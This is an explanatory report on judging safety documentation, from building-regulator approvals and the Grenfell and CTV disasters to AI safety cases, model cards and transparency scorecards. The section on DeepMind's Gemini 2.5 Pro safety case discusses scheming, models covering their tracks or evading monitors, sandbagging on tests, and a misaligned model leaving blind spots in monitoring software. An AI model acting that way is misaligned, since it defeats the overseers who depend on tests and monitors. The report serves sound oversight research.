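The approval rate still rose from 68% in January to 92% in November when counted the same way throughout. A change in the types of project can't explain the later part of this rise. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported April to June approval rates of 89% for new buildings and conversions, 85% for work on the outside of existing buildings and 73% for internal work. By November, all three were above 90%. If the mix of projects had stayed the same as in spring, the overall rate would still have reached 92%.

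Applications may be improving. In June, the regulator published new guidance on the detail it expects and on common faults. It also partly credits better applications for faster decisions on external repairs, according to the Fire Industry Association's *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026). But there was little sign of improvement at the first check. Invalid and withdrawn applications made up 52% of closed applications in the January figures and 47% in the August figures. Applications that passed this check may have improved more.

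The designs themselves may also be safer. When the regulator asks how smoke will leave a corridor, the applicant may discover that the corridor needs a vent, and adding one makes the building safer and approval more likely. Or the applicant may just supply a missing calculation, which makes approval more likely without making the building safer.

Help from the regulator's staff has clearly mattered. Account managers now work with applicants on difficult cases. In the January figures, the regulator approved 87% of the older applications for new buildings, after a median of 37 weeks, and wrote that it strove "to do all we can to achieve successful outcomes". A new team handling recent applications had approved only 5 of the 17 that got past the first check. Timing explains some of this gap, because the team had only just started and approvals usually take longer than rejections. Still, an applicant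 with a poor first file could evidently succeed if officials spent long enough helping to fix it.

The approval rate excludes open applications, so account managers can also raise it by keeping a weak application open instead of rejecting it. The regulator had 1,159 open applications in January and 1,687 in November, though some of the increase came from developers who applied early to avoid a new levy in October.

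An approval with requirements lets work begin on condition that the applicant does something more, such as supplying further details. The headline rate doesn't separate these approvals from full ones. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) gives a breakdown to the end of May for cases that outside engineering firms helped assess. It approved 28% of the new buildings outright and 35% with requirements. For refurbishments, the figures were 56% and 1%. Requirements could therefore account for many of the approvals of new buildings, but probably not for much of the overall rise, since refurbishments make up most decisions.

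The regulator may also have become more lenient. It faced criticism over waits that averaged 36 weeks in July 2025, as Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports. It then set a target of approving at least 65% of external repair applications in 2026, which it could reach by helping applicants or by asking less of them. It has also set up a panel to make decisions more consistent, which could remove unjustified objections or justified ones. These changes don't prove that reviewers have lowered their standards, and the regulator has hired more staff, which should allow closer scrutiny. But the approval rate alone is not enough to determine whether standards have fallen.

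Researchers could distinguish between these explanations if the regulator gave them the original applications, the approved versions and the correspondence in between.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better files | Engineers who don't know the date or outcome find recent first submissions clearer and more complete, but the designs no safer |
| Safer designs | The same engineers find fewer hazards in recent first submissions |
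| Account managers | First submissions are no better than before, but applicants correct more faults during the review |
| Approval with requirements | Conditional approvals account for the rise, while the share approved outright stays flat |
| Softer review | Reviewers now approve copies of applications that the regulator rejected in 2025, or miss more errors planted in test applications |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. The test for softer review is the most important for safety, and the regulator could run it without waiting for construction to finish. The regulator would need to remove names and dates and use reviewers who had not seen the original applications.

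### From approved plans to finished buildings

*Building control approval application data* (Building Safety Regulator, November 2026) states that well-prepared applications progress about 50% faster than poorer ones. It does not explain how the regulator measured preparation. A 30-week decision would take 15 weeks if "50% faster" means half the time, or 20 weeks if it means one and a half times the speed. Staff may also call an application well prepared because it raised few questions, in which case it would be faster almost by definition. The statement is about speed, not the chance of approval, but delays are expensive for developers, so a well-prepared application would be worth paying for even if reviewers approved buildings purely on merit.

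The regulator has begun to compare approved plans with building sites. *Building Safety Regulator clears 18,000-plus residential units at Gateway 2* (Fire Safety Matters, 2026) reports that work had started on 126 new buildings by the end of August, and that inspectors had found a small number of cases where the work did not match the agreed design and needed correction. We can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing the number of inspections and how the regulator chose the sites. The comparison also can't find faults in the approved design, because a builder who follows an unsafe plan exactly would pass.

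Gateway 3 should eventually provide more evidence. No new building that passed gateway 2 had reached it by November 2026, so its early results come mostly from refurbishments. In the latest 12-week period, the regulator counted 42 decisions at gateway 3, including 11 applications returned as invalid, for instance because mandatory safety documents were missing. The other 31 were approvals, which gives an approval rate of 74%, but the method used for gateway 2 would exclude the invalid applications and give 100%.

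Even gateway 3 depends heavily on documents. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes approval there as a test of record-keeping. Good records help an inspector check work now hidden inside walls, but only if someone compares a sample of them with the building. Nobody will know whether buildings with better applications are safer until many of the approved buildings have been in use for years.

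### Grenfell Tower

Two disasters that predate the gateway system show what reviewers had in front of them when they approved buildings in which people later died. Because these cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, examined how a 24-storey block of flats came to be covered in combustible materials. During a refurbishment, contractors had fitted aluminium panels with a flammable plastic core over insulation that was mostly combustible foam. The building control department of the local council, Kensington and Chelsea, was responsible for checking that the work complied with the regulations. It issued a completion certificate in July 2016, less than a year before the fire.

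The file on the refurbishment was poor. The fire consultants wrote in their strategy that the changes would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building, and that a later version would confirm this, but they never produced one. The council's surveyor, who had a heavy workload, did not obtain the missing analysis. The inquiry found that the department had failed to examine the design and choice of materials properly, and that the council bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the finished building.

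This case counts against the idea that reviewers approve whatever is best documented, because the file had an obvious gap. A surveyor who insisted on a complete file would have had to ask how the new walls would behave in a fire, and that attention to documentation could have saved lives.

The product certificates looked authoritative but were misleading. In 2008, the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, issued a certificate indicating that the panels could meet the surface fire rating in official guidance. The manufacturer, Arconic, did not give the certifier its earlier test results, in which the panels performed far worse when bent into cassettes, the form later used on most of the tower. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, which the company denies.

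Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a large fire test with a wall that contained extra fire-resistant boards, but did not mention the boards in its marketing. A national body representing council building control departments then certified the product using wording supplied by Celotex. It had relied on the applicant's account, as had the reviewers who certified fictitious products for Energy Star.

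These certificates support a narrower version of the concern about documentation. Architects, contractors and officials could mistake a certificate for independent evidence about the planned wall when it described a different form of the panel or a different test wall. To discover this, a reviewer needed the full test reports, including the bad results, and had to compare the tested wall with the one on the drawings, since better writing would not have exposed the mismatch.

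### The CTV building

The six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) building in Christchurch, New Zealand, collapsed in the earthquake of February 22, 2011, killing 115 people. In 2012, the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission traced the building's weaknesses to its original 1986 design. The engineer who did most of the structural work had little experience with buildings of this kind, and the commission found that his firm had not supervised him adequately.

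Graeme Tapper, the city council's deputy buildings engineer, reviewed the file and wrote to the design firm in August 1986. He asked for missing information and raised structural questions, including how the floors connected to the walls meant to brace the building against earthquakes. The council still issued a permit the following month. The commission concluded that the design broke the council's own rules in important respects and that the council should not have approved it.

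The commission concluded that Alan Reay, the head of the design firm, probably convinced Tapper's superior, Bryan Bluck, that the concerns were unfounded, and that Tapper then signed. Reay disputed this. Tapper and Bluck had both died before the hearings, so the commission relied on documents and other people's memories. This conclusion is therefore less certain than its findings about the structure, which anyone can check against the drawings.

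The file was poor, but it did not hide the problem that worried Tapper. If the commission was right, the applicant won approval by persuasion rather than through the documents. The case therefore counts against the claim that good documentation wins approval, although it shows that an applicant's standing and persuasiveness can outweigh a technical objection. A rule requiring written evidence to resolve a written objection might have helped, because the firm would have had to produce calculations that another engineer could check.

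Less than four years later, in 1990, a consulting firm reviewed the building for a possible buyer and found the weakness in the connections. It reported that some floors were not properly tied to one of the main walls. Workers added steel ties on three levels in 1991. They did not strengthen the columns or the joints between columns and beams, which were also too weak to withstand a severe earthquake.

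## Reading an AI safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to write down why the evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning one step at a time. This should make it harder to win approval by persuasion alone, as the CTV building's design firm may have done.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a bank wants to let an AI model write code for its payment system for six months. The main claim of its safety case is that the model will not cause a serious fault in the live system during that time. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the model can't change the live system without an engineer's approval, and the second is that engineers reject changes that would cause a serious fault. As evidence for the first, the bank reports that the model failed to get round the approval step in 500 attempts. For the second, it reports a trial in which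 engineers rejected 48 of 50 faulty changes.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Here, it is that every change goes to an engineer and engineers stop the dangerous ones, so none reaches the live system. Writing this out exposes a gap, because engineers who miss 2 of 50 faulty changes would let through about 4 in 100. The bank therefore also needs evidence on how often the model writes faulty changes, or else a weaker main claim.

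Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds, which differ in what they challenge.

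| Defeater | What it attacks | Example from the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Last month the model changed the live system without approval |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The 500 attempts used an older version of the model |
| Undercutting | The step from one level to the next | Two changes that are harmless separately may cause a fault together |

If a rebutting defeater holds up, the claim is false. An undermining or undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing it.

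### How a safety case can persuade without being right

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave published a review of the accident in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft. According to the passage Diemert and colleagues quote, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

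Haddon-Cave found the Nimrod file riddled with errors, so, like the Grenfell Tower file, it is no example of polish hiding a danger.

Hawkins summarises a more general criticism that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made in 2011 and later work. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. They often write the case after the system is finished, when it is too late to influence the design and they are under pressure to conclude that the system is safe. They may also learn nothing from writing the case if they see the task as producing a document.

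Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, accept part of this. They consider the risk of confirmation bias credible and concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, as it is for most safety activities. But they reject criticisms that assume developers always write safety cases at the end of a project. Leveson's complaint about timing still describes a common practice, however. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) write in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that engineers have traditionally treated the safety case as a "wrapping up" activity.

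Not everyone agrees about confirmation bias. In a mailing-list exchange with Leveson, Ladkin (2014, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*) cited a study in which it played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But a safety case can be free of fallacies and still leave out an important hazard. Haddon-Cave complained that the Nimrod safety case had missed the key dangers, and a reader can't find those by checking the logic of the written argument.

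The notation may contribute to the problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects the structure of the argument. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, since an analyst who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, but one experiment by one engineer can't settle the question.

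Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that his employer, BlackBerry QNX, prepared six safety cases between 2010 and 2016 for its operating system, which is certified for use in road vehicles. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company's engineers tried to argue that the system was unsafe and then to eliminate each of those arguments. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took so long to fix that the company sent the certifier 13 formal requests for extra time.

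One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on new code. They said yes when the company asked whether they followed the process. But when it asked whether they could think of a time they hadn't, some said that colleagues did not always publish new results after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a chance to mention it.

QNX had no comparison group, and some problems may have arisen after 2016. But the company had also written each of the earlier cases in a second notation, designed to express doubt and measure confidence, and this had not revealed the problems. Changing the question therefore seems to have mattered more than the notation.

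A tree diagram can also look more like a proof than it is. No program checks the steps the way Lean's kernel checks a mathematical proof, and a line between two boxes only records that someone thought one supported the other. The tree can also hide a weakness that separate branches share. Hobbs and colleagues built an example about a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence. Their software flagged a fictional engineer who had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved nearly all the other verification reports, so doubting her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the main claim by 68%. The percentage depends on the confidence levels they put in, but a reviewer can look for the same pattern by listing who checked what.

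Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias. Training may also help. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports an experiment in which training reduced the bias among most of the national risk analysts in one European country. Those analysts forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, so the benefit might not carry over to safety cases.

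### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. They left open whether the model had such goals, but argued that it would need two abilities to do severe harm by scheming. One is *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans, to get past the company's oversight. The other is basic *situational awareness*, which means knowing and being able to use relevant facts about itself and its surroundings. If severe harm requires both, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, and the company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

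The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a reviewer has to check whether severe harm requires both abilities and whether the tests show that the model lacks one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a team led by Stephen Barrett. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Together they knew about safety engineering, machine learning, model testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the team worked from published documents. METR, an independent evaluator, had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

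At four person-months a case, one person could review three a year. A regulator with few staff would have to choose which steps are worth the time.

The six reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Their notes from this reading already contained many of their eventual objections, and the members with more relevant experience spotted more. The team credits its structured method, Assurance 2.0, with bringing out important concerns. But nobody reviewed the case without the method for comparison, and Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop it, also worked on the review. The reviewers' experience may have mattered as much. The structured analysis also left out a few good points from the first reading, such as that a model might be able to scheme to some degree rather than fully or not at all. Reviewers should therefore reread their first notes before they finish.

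### Fix the decision and the claim

Before assessing the argument, a reviewer needs to know which decision it supports. Barrett's team could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card cited the case, but a later version of DeepMind's frontier safety framework described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory.

The team applied the standards for a deployment decision, so DeepMind could fairly answer some of the criticism by saying that it had only published research. But a customer who sees a safety case cited in a model card may well assume that the company relied on it. A developer can prevent this by stating in one sentence what the case is for.

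The reviewer should then write out the main claim in full. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning if its goals conflicted with its developer's. It used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract, and mostly discussed harm through scheming in the text. Someone who looked only at the diagram might think DeepMind had also ruled out misuse and accidents.

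Other parts of the claim were also vague. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It did not define severe harm, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. But the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and AI developers are working to improve some of them because planning and an awareness of context make a model more useful.

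The team noticed many of these gaps early. With closer contact, it could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information before analysing anything else. A regulator that can return an incomplete case should do so, as the FDA does when it refuses to file an incomplete application.

### Draw up risk pathways before reading the developer's

A *risk pathway* is a sequence of events through which the system could cause serious harm. Reviewers who start from the developer's list of pathways are likely to think of variations on it. Barrett's team recommends that reviewers make their own list first, but did not fully manage this itself, because everyone had read DeepMind's case before brainstorming. A reviewer could do better by starting with a description of the system and leaving the safety argument until the list is done.

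The team worked out four kinds of pathway:

- A misaligned model helps to write the company's monitoring software and leaves blind spots, which a more capable successor exploits.
- Staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own safety systems, even though no model has misbehaved.
- A misaligned model causes harm directly by combining steps that each look innocent.
- An employee gives a model too much access or too little supervision, and it causes harm that nobody intended.

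In one example of the last kind, an engineer lets a coding assistant change settings on an important system. A colleague approves the change without noticing the danger, and the resulting failure spreads to cloud customers such as airlines and payment processors. Stealth and situational awareness might contribute, but the team considered neither necessary, so the accident could happen even if DeepMind's tests had measured both perfectly.

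However, the pathways through over-reliance and employee error involve accidents rather than scheming, so they count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram but barely weaken the narrower claim in its text. Reviewers can't tell whether they have refuted the claim until they settle its wording.

### List the defeaters

Two members of the team went through every element of the argument. Each took one branch, wrote down any reason for doubt (a *defeater*) and then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. The company had acknowledged, for example, that an AI model can act too fast for people to supervise, that the tests had compared the model with very few humans, and that the model might have *sandbagged*, or deliberately done badly on the tests.

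A reviewer who only counted defeaters would penalise DeepMind for disclosing them. A less open developer would have listed fewer, even if its case had the same weaknesses. A fairer reviewer would ask what the developer did about each defeater. DeepMind argued that its case would hold for the near future despite the defeaters, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

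The most important defeaters the team added concern what DeepMind had tested. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, but a model in use also has tools, stored memory and software that links many steps together, which can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running doesn't need to if an engineer's instructions include that information.

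Diemert and colleagues warn that listing doubts doesn't by itself eliminate confirmation bias, because someone must still judge whether the list is complete. Reviewers can partly check its completeness against the risk pathways. If a pathway leads to severe harm and no defeater on the list would have revealed it, the list is missing something.

### Compare each result under both answers

A test result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to one piece of evidence at a time.

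In DeepMind's best stealth tests, the model had to cover its tracks after doing something forbidden, or phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should do well on these, so failure is evidence that a model lacks it. Another test required the model to break rules as part of a long-term strategy. Failing that test is weaker evidence, because a stealthy model might fail if it were bad at planning. In other tests, models tried to steer people towards a bad decision, and succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time. That result depends on how persuasive the models were and how rushed the people were, as well as on stealth.

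DeepMind had 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine had the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The team therefore counted roughly three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and that an aware model that is clumsy with tools fails 60% of the time. Each failure is then about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by about 157, but three would multiply them by only about 4.

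Barrett's team did not publish numerical ratios, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. It used verbal grades instead.

| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
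| The model lacks the ability in actual use | Weak | Weak |

Weak support for the last claim means that DeepMind's results would not have been very surprising even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had the relevant abilities in actual use, not that the model could scheme. The two people who did this weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the grades themselves directly useful. They recommend it if time permits, so a reviewer in a hurry could reserve it for the one or two results the case depends on most.

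### Write counter-cases

A *counter-case* is a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. Writing one makes reviewers connect their doubts and support them with evidence, which gives the developer specific objections to answer.

Barrett's team wrote three. In one, they argue that the tests could not support the conclusions DeepMind drew from them, partly because the company had not ruled out sandbagging. They also question whether testing alone could ever be enough. For systems that can do severe harm, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Even under ideal conditions, a tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that.

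Another counter-case is that DeepMind examined the product but not the organisation behind it. Test results for one version of a model may not hold after an update, and they can't show whether managers would keep up supervision when it became expensive.

The remaining counter-case is against DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. From this premise, the company inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the team found only a short paragraph of general reasoning in the paper. The team named three counterexamples, including one at the bank Société Générale, and described the other two in detail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August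 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past ordinary controls without skilled deception.

The Knight Capital loss was well below the $1 billion that the team had set for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike contradicts the premise by that definition. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would need some stealth to make a dangerous change look ordinary. But if reviewers can miss a disastrous fault that nobody tried to hide, a saboteur may not need the stealth of the most skilled humans. CrowdStrike therefore weakens DeepMind's stealth threshold more than the idea that stealth matters.

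### Separate faults of form from faults of substance

Barrett's team mixed together objections to DeepMind's evidence and objections to how DeepMind presented its case. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking whether the developer could resolve an objection by rewriting the document, without new evidence or any change to the system.

| Objection | Would a rewrite resolve it? | What else might it take? |
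|---|---|---|
| The diagram attaches evidence to claims without explaining the connection | Yes, if there is a good explanation | Different evidence, if there isn't |
| The main claim is broader than the argument | Yes, by narrowing it | Evidence on accidents and misuse, to keep it broad |
| The case doesn't define "severe harm" | Partly | Evidence that fits the definition |
| Nothing shows that human oversight works | No | Records of what reviewers and monitors catch |
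| The situational awareness tests are narrow | No | New tests, including some with memory and several sessions |
| The model may have sandbagged | No | Tests designed to detect or prevent it |

Some complaints about notation matter. The team objected that DeepMind used an either/or argument, which CAE guidance discourages. This is harmless if severe harm requires both abilities, since lacking one is then enough to prevent it, but it is a serious fault if a model can do severe harm with only one. The notation rule helped the reviewers find this premise, but they still had to check whether it was true.

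The team wants developers to submit safety cases in a structured format such as CAE. This could again reward better writing. A developer could hire a specialist to add the missing definitions and explanations, which would reduce the visible faults without changing the system. The QNX cases followed the format and satisfied auditors while more than 20 problems went unnoticed.

AI models make it even easier to comply with the format. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) explored using GPT-4 to write safety cases in a form that software or people can turn into GSN diagrams, and models have improved greatly since. Developers may also use language models to check safety cases, but researchers have paid little attention to bias in automated evaluation, according to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026).

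The format is still useful because it makes a developer commit to claims that others can refute. Barrett's team could attack DeepMind's premise about oversight because DeepMind had stated it, and the team praised the case as unusually explicit. Reviewers can get this benefit without rewarding polish if they return any case that doesn't state its claims clearly and give no further credit for presentation to those that do. They could check whether this works by planting flaws in well-formatted cases and seeing whether the flaws are caught.

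### Challenge the case while the system can still change

By the time an outside reviewer finds a serious flaw, the developer may have finished the model. Hawkins proposes a six-stage method for challenging the safety case earlier. The developer drafts one level of the argument, looks for reasons it might be wrong now or become wrong later, and addresses them before starting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case, possibly several times during development, and the developer updates it when the system or its use changes.

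His example is an insulin pump. The developer starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, then divides that claim into narrower ones about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A challenger might ask at this point whether the list leaves out a hazard. If it does, the engineers can still redesign the pump.

Hawkins also separates the argument about risks from the argument for trusting the evidence, which covers matters such as the testers' competence. He warns that mixing the two can make the case so long that readers lose sight of the hazards. He illustrates the method but does not test whether it leads to safer pumps. Outside reviewers can still use it by asking which challenges led the developer to change the system. A developer that can't name any may have written the case after making all its decisions.

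Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think this is a general problem with AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI safety researchers, including Buhl and colleagues, borrowed the term "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly rely on tests of a finished model that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can be rigorous, but fear that the result could be "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the developer has already decided.

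They also argue that if AI developers drop the traditional methods, they can't justify safety cases by pointing to the record of other industries. This is a fair point about consistency, but that record is uncertain, and Habli was also one of the three researchers who called the evidence for safety cases poor. A departure from traditional practice therefore doesn't prove that an AI safety case is unreliable. The objection about timing is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that record. A developer that finds a hazard during training has more ways to deal with it than one that finds it just before release.

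### Ask whether anyone understands the case

Reviewers used to be able to assume that whoever wrote a good safety case understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that they no longer can, because developers are in a hurry and AI models can produce a coherent case that nobody has thought through. The STOC conference committee had the same worry about research papers.

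One proposal is to assess the person who decides whether to deploy the system. That person would write down what they understand about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they are framing the decision that way. For each of these, they would have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

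Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that they can distinguish real understanding from a good imitation. The written statement has an obvious weakness, since an AI model could write that too.

Live questions are harder to prepare for, especially if the file doesn't contain the answers. A reviewer of the DeepMind case could ask the executive responsible how the argument would change if the model gained a memory that lasted between sessions. An executive who understood the case should realise that the situational awareness tests would then support the argument even less, because most of them covered only a single session.

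## Reading model cards and frontier safety frameworks

Unlike safety cases, model cards and frontier safety frameworks often contain no argument for a reviewer to challenge, so the reviewer has to work out what would follow if everything in them were true.

An accurate model card shows that a model gave certain results under certain conditions. The model could still be dangerous, because the developer may have tested for the wrong thing or released the model despite a bad result. A frontier safety framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, so outsiders need other evidence to find out whether the company kept it.

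### What model cards contain and whether users care

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It covers 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to the sharing platform Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card. Most cards had a section on training the model, but few had one on its limitations or test results.

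| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A section of a model card can be filled in without anyone having thought about its subject. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template of a tool that automatically builds models and writes part of the card.

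Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. That doesn't show that cards attract users, since a developer with a popular model has more reason to write one. To test for an effect, one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. Each card took about 40 minutes. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone.

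Weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) among the 16 models in the second batch, with no significant change in the comparison group. Among the 26 models in the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too. The 29% rise is weak evidence, because a single model whose downloads tripled would raise the average across 16 models by 12.5 percentage points.

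Even a firm result would support only the weakest claim about documentation. As in the experiment with edited economics papers, the descriptions improved while the models stayed the same. But people download a model to try it, often for free, and a good card may attract downloads simply by explaining how to run the model. The study did not measure whether anyone judged the models safe or whether the models were safe.

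*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a more recent set of 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand what the model does internally. The two studies chose and scored cards differently, so the difference between their evaluation figures, 15.4% and over 90%, doesn't show how much cards have improved.

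### What the public scorecards count

Reviewers who lack time to read every company's documents may turn to a scorecard. Three scorecards cover frontier developers in detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria.

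A company could satisfy many of these indicators just by publishing the right text. Sorting them by their published definitions gives roughly the following counts.

| Scorecard | Indicators | Writing alone is enough | Mixed | Needs outside evidence or a released item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| AI Safety Index | 37 | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| SaferAI's framework scores | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

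The six exceptions in the transparency index require a company to release something outsiders can use: the model's weights, the code to train and run it, its visible reasoning, and the materials to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. The nine in the AI Safety Index include four benchmarks run on the models, outside testing before release, and the company's record of incidents. Some cases are debatable, such as a bug bounty, which a company announces in writing but outsiders can try. Reclassifying a few would not change the overall pattern.

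SaferAI's count is the most extreme because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. Even their criterion on external audits rates commitments, so the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for committing to annual audits, whether or not any had taken place. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices could score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They also give credit for having a threshold even if the company set it too high to catch a dangerous model.

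The transparency index shows how much a company can raise its score by responding to the researchers. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Part of that difference came from greater openness, since the self-reporting companies also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on items already public, such as released weights or terms of use.

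It would be a mistake to read IBM's 95 out of 100 as a safety grade, but none of this discredits the index as a measure of transparency, which is supposed to rise when companies disclose more. Wan and colleagues argue that the public needs information to hold powerful companies to account, and that measuring disclosure encourages companies to provide it. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time because of the index.

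Stelling and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that unpublished commitments shouldn't count because a framework exists so that outsiders can hold a company to it. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators on which public information could distinguish between companies. It must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

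The institute's grades roughly show how far a company's documentation differs from its performance. Meta received a C− for its safety framework but a D− for current harms, the area that relies most on outside evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, received a D− for frameworks but a C− for current harms. The two areas are still related, since Anthropic scored highest in both and Mistral failed both. Small differences mean little, because the harms grade also covers matters such as military use and each expert could weigh the indicators as they liked.

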